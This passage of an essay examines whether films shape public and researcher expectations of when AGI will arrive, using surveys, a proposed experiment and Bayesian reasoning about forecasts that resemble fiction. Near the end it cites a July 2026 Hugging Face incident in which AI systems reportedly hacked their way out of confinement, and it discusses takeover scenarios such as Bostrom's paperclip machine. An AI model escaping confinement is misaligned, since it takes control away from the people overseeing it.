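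The difference between public and researcher forecasts was still large in 2023. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports on AIMS, a series of surveys of American adults. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the median expected wait was two years for AGI and five years each for human-level AI and superintelligence. Researchers surveyed the same year gave a combined forecast of 2047 for machines that could do every task.

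In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed Americans. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 49 percent expected AI to match experts within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The survey also found that few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. If films had shaped these expectations, one might expect many people to believe in a sudden leap like the one in *Terminator 2*.

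Swedes gave very different answers. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed 1,026 people in 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), and only 28 percent thought AI would ever lead to machines that could do every type of job as well as people. Most of those who did expected it to take more than 20 years. Hollywood films are popular in Sweden too, so films alone can't explain why Americans expect human-level AI so soon.

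Differences between the questions probably explain part of the contrast. The AIMS medians leave out people who answered "never." A median calculated this way would be five years even if 60 percent of people said "never" and the rest said five years. The Swedish question also asked about every type of job, and even researchers give much later dates when a question mentions occupations instead of tasks. The wording may also explain why more Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34 percent) than machines that could do every job (28 percent). Another possible explanation is that films have made the uncontrollable machine a familiar idea, while few films show a machine that can do every job. The survey does not show which explanation is right.

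In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), the public and AI researchers estimated when AI would have experiences of its own, which is close to what happens when a machine becomes conscious in a film. Both groups gave a median date of 2030 for a 10 percent chance and 2050 for a 50 percent chance. This counts against the idea that films give the public a shorter timeline than researchers. It doesn't rule out an influence on both groups, because AI researchers watch science fiction too.

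In 2023, Anthis and colleagues asked Americans when AI would be sentient, and the median answer was five years, or 2028. Another survey asked nearly the same question and got a date of 2050, which shows how much the method of asking can matter. Films would need to have a very large effect to stand out against a difference of this size.

How much people fear AI is a poor guide to how soon they expect AGI. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a March 2026 poll of 1,004 registered voters, found that 52 percent were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. But someone can be very concerned about an event that seems unlikely or a century away.

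### An experiment on expected dates

An experiment could measure how fiction affects when people expect AGI. Researchers would make a short film about a machine that becomes able to do any job, and randomly assign participants to one of three groups. The first group would see a version set in 2031, the second the same film set in 2090, and the third a film with nothing to do with AI. A month later, in what looked like an unrelated survey, everyone would estimate the chance that a machine will be able to do a specified list of tasks by 2035. They could also answer "never."

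A difference between the first two groups would show that viewers pick up dates from fiction. If both of these groups gave higher estimates than the third, the story itself would be making AGI seem closer. The month's delay matters because people who have just seen a number often give answers close to it, even if they know it is irrelevant.

The study would have to be larger than it might seem, because people's estimates vary so much. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ percentage points between two groups, using the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, each group needs about

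$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their answers. When the public estimated the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034, the standard deviation was 31.6 points. If answers about human-level AI varied as much, detecting a five-point difference would take about 625 people per group, or 940 if a third of them failed to return for the second survey.

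The researchers should also report the spread of the answers, not only the average. If the film raised half of the viewers' estimates by ten points and lowered the other half's by ten, the average would stay the same even though every viewer's estimate had changed.

Showing people one short film is a weak test of how a lifetime of films shapes their expectations. A second study could follow several thousand teenagers for years, recording what they watch and what they expect of AI. The results would be harder to interpret, because teenagers who already expect AGI soon may choose to watch more science fiction, but asking about their expectations repeatedly would show which came first. Even if both studies found that films make people expect AGI sooner, that would explain the public's views without showing whether they are correct.

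### Arguing from films

Skeptics often dismiss a forecast by saying it sounds like fiction. The Wire's *Thinking intelligently about machine intelligence* compares people who predict AGI to the leaders of doomsday cults, and finds the same crude fear of a machine takeover in films such as *2001* and *The Terminator*. City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?* makes a similar case against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a machine that uses up the world's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. The article calls this very early science fiction, taken straight from *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a 1797 poem in which an enchanted broom will not stop fetching water.

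The comparison is good, but it doesn't weaken Bostrom's argument. The broom causes a flood because it does what the apprentice told it to do and he doesn't know how to stop it, which is the problem Bostrom had in mind. The article also says that Bostrom expects machines to be hostile, but the paperclip machine isn't hostile to people. Films usually show hostile machines, so the skeptic, rather than Bostrom, seems to be drawing on films here.

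People who worry about AI also accuse others of drawing their expectations from fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most alarmed, warned in a 2007 essay against treating films as evidence, because a writer chooses events to suit the story. Some popular reassurances resemble fiction too. The claim that we could always pull the plug recalls the scene in *2001* in which an astronaut disconnects HAL, and the idea that AI will remain an obedient tool is familiar from the ship's computer in *Star Trek*.

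Fiction covers so many possible futures that nearly any forecast will resemble some story. In a 2013 post, Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* answers the claim that science fiction has taught Americans to fear autonomous weapons by pointing out that it also contains many harmless armed robots. Nader's respondents were likewise more likely to associate AI in entertainment with helpful robots than with killer ones. How much a resemblance to fiction should lower our confidence in a forecast depends on how much more common it is among false forecasts than among true ones:

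$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{resembles a story})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{resembles a story})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{resembles a story}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{resembles a story}\mid\text{false})}$$

Suppose that 95 percent of false forecasts and 90 percent of true ones resemble some story. If a forecast seemed 50 percent likely, learning that it resembles a story would lower that to about 49 percent. A detailed match with a particular film would be a stronger reason for doubt. Someone who predicts that a military network will become self-aware and start a nuclear war within a month probably got the idea from a film.

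Even a forecast that comes from fiction can be right. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel about atomic bombs in which a scientist discovers in 1933 how to release atomic energy. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the following year. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine." Wells was lucky with the date, but anyone who had rejected the possibility of atomic weapons because the idea came from a novel would have been wrong.

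*Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) is another, more recent example of why the parts of a film plot need to be judged separately. Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies, complains of a "Skynet fallacy," meaning that predictions of an AI catastrophe rely too heavily on science fiction. He then considers a newspaper article that imagines AI systems hacking their way out of confinement and designing a deadly virus. He finds the virus less plausible but accepts that AI systems are already hacking their way out, citing a July 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Half of the scenario had come true, but no one could have identified which half from its resemblance to a film.

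In The Contrarian, a researcher at the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people talk about public issues, raises a different objection to how politicians discussed that incident with OpenAI's agents. She writes that policymakers described the agents like characters from *Terminator 2*. She argues that stories of paradise and of apocalypse both make AI seem unstoppable, even though companies make it and laws can restrict it. This is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it is about how people should respond to AI and has no bearing on how soon AI will be able to do a given task.

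To show that fiction has distorted people's expectations of AI, a critic also needs an independent estimate of what is realistic. In 2018 the Royal Society wrote that many popular stories were about things that were "decades if not centuries away" or made up a tiny part of current research. Its list of extreme hopes included a machine that could provide companionship, but people were using chatbots for this within about five years. In this case, the experts' sense of what was realistic was also mistaken, and films were a better guide.

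The skeptics' claim that expectations of AGI come from fiction is strongest against someone whose only reason for expecting AGI soon is a film. Once that person notices where the idea came from, they have no reason left to hold it, although it may still be true. The argument is much weaker against forecasters who have their own evidence. For example, METR's estimates of the length of task that models can finish depend on how the models perform, so fiction doesn't affect them.
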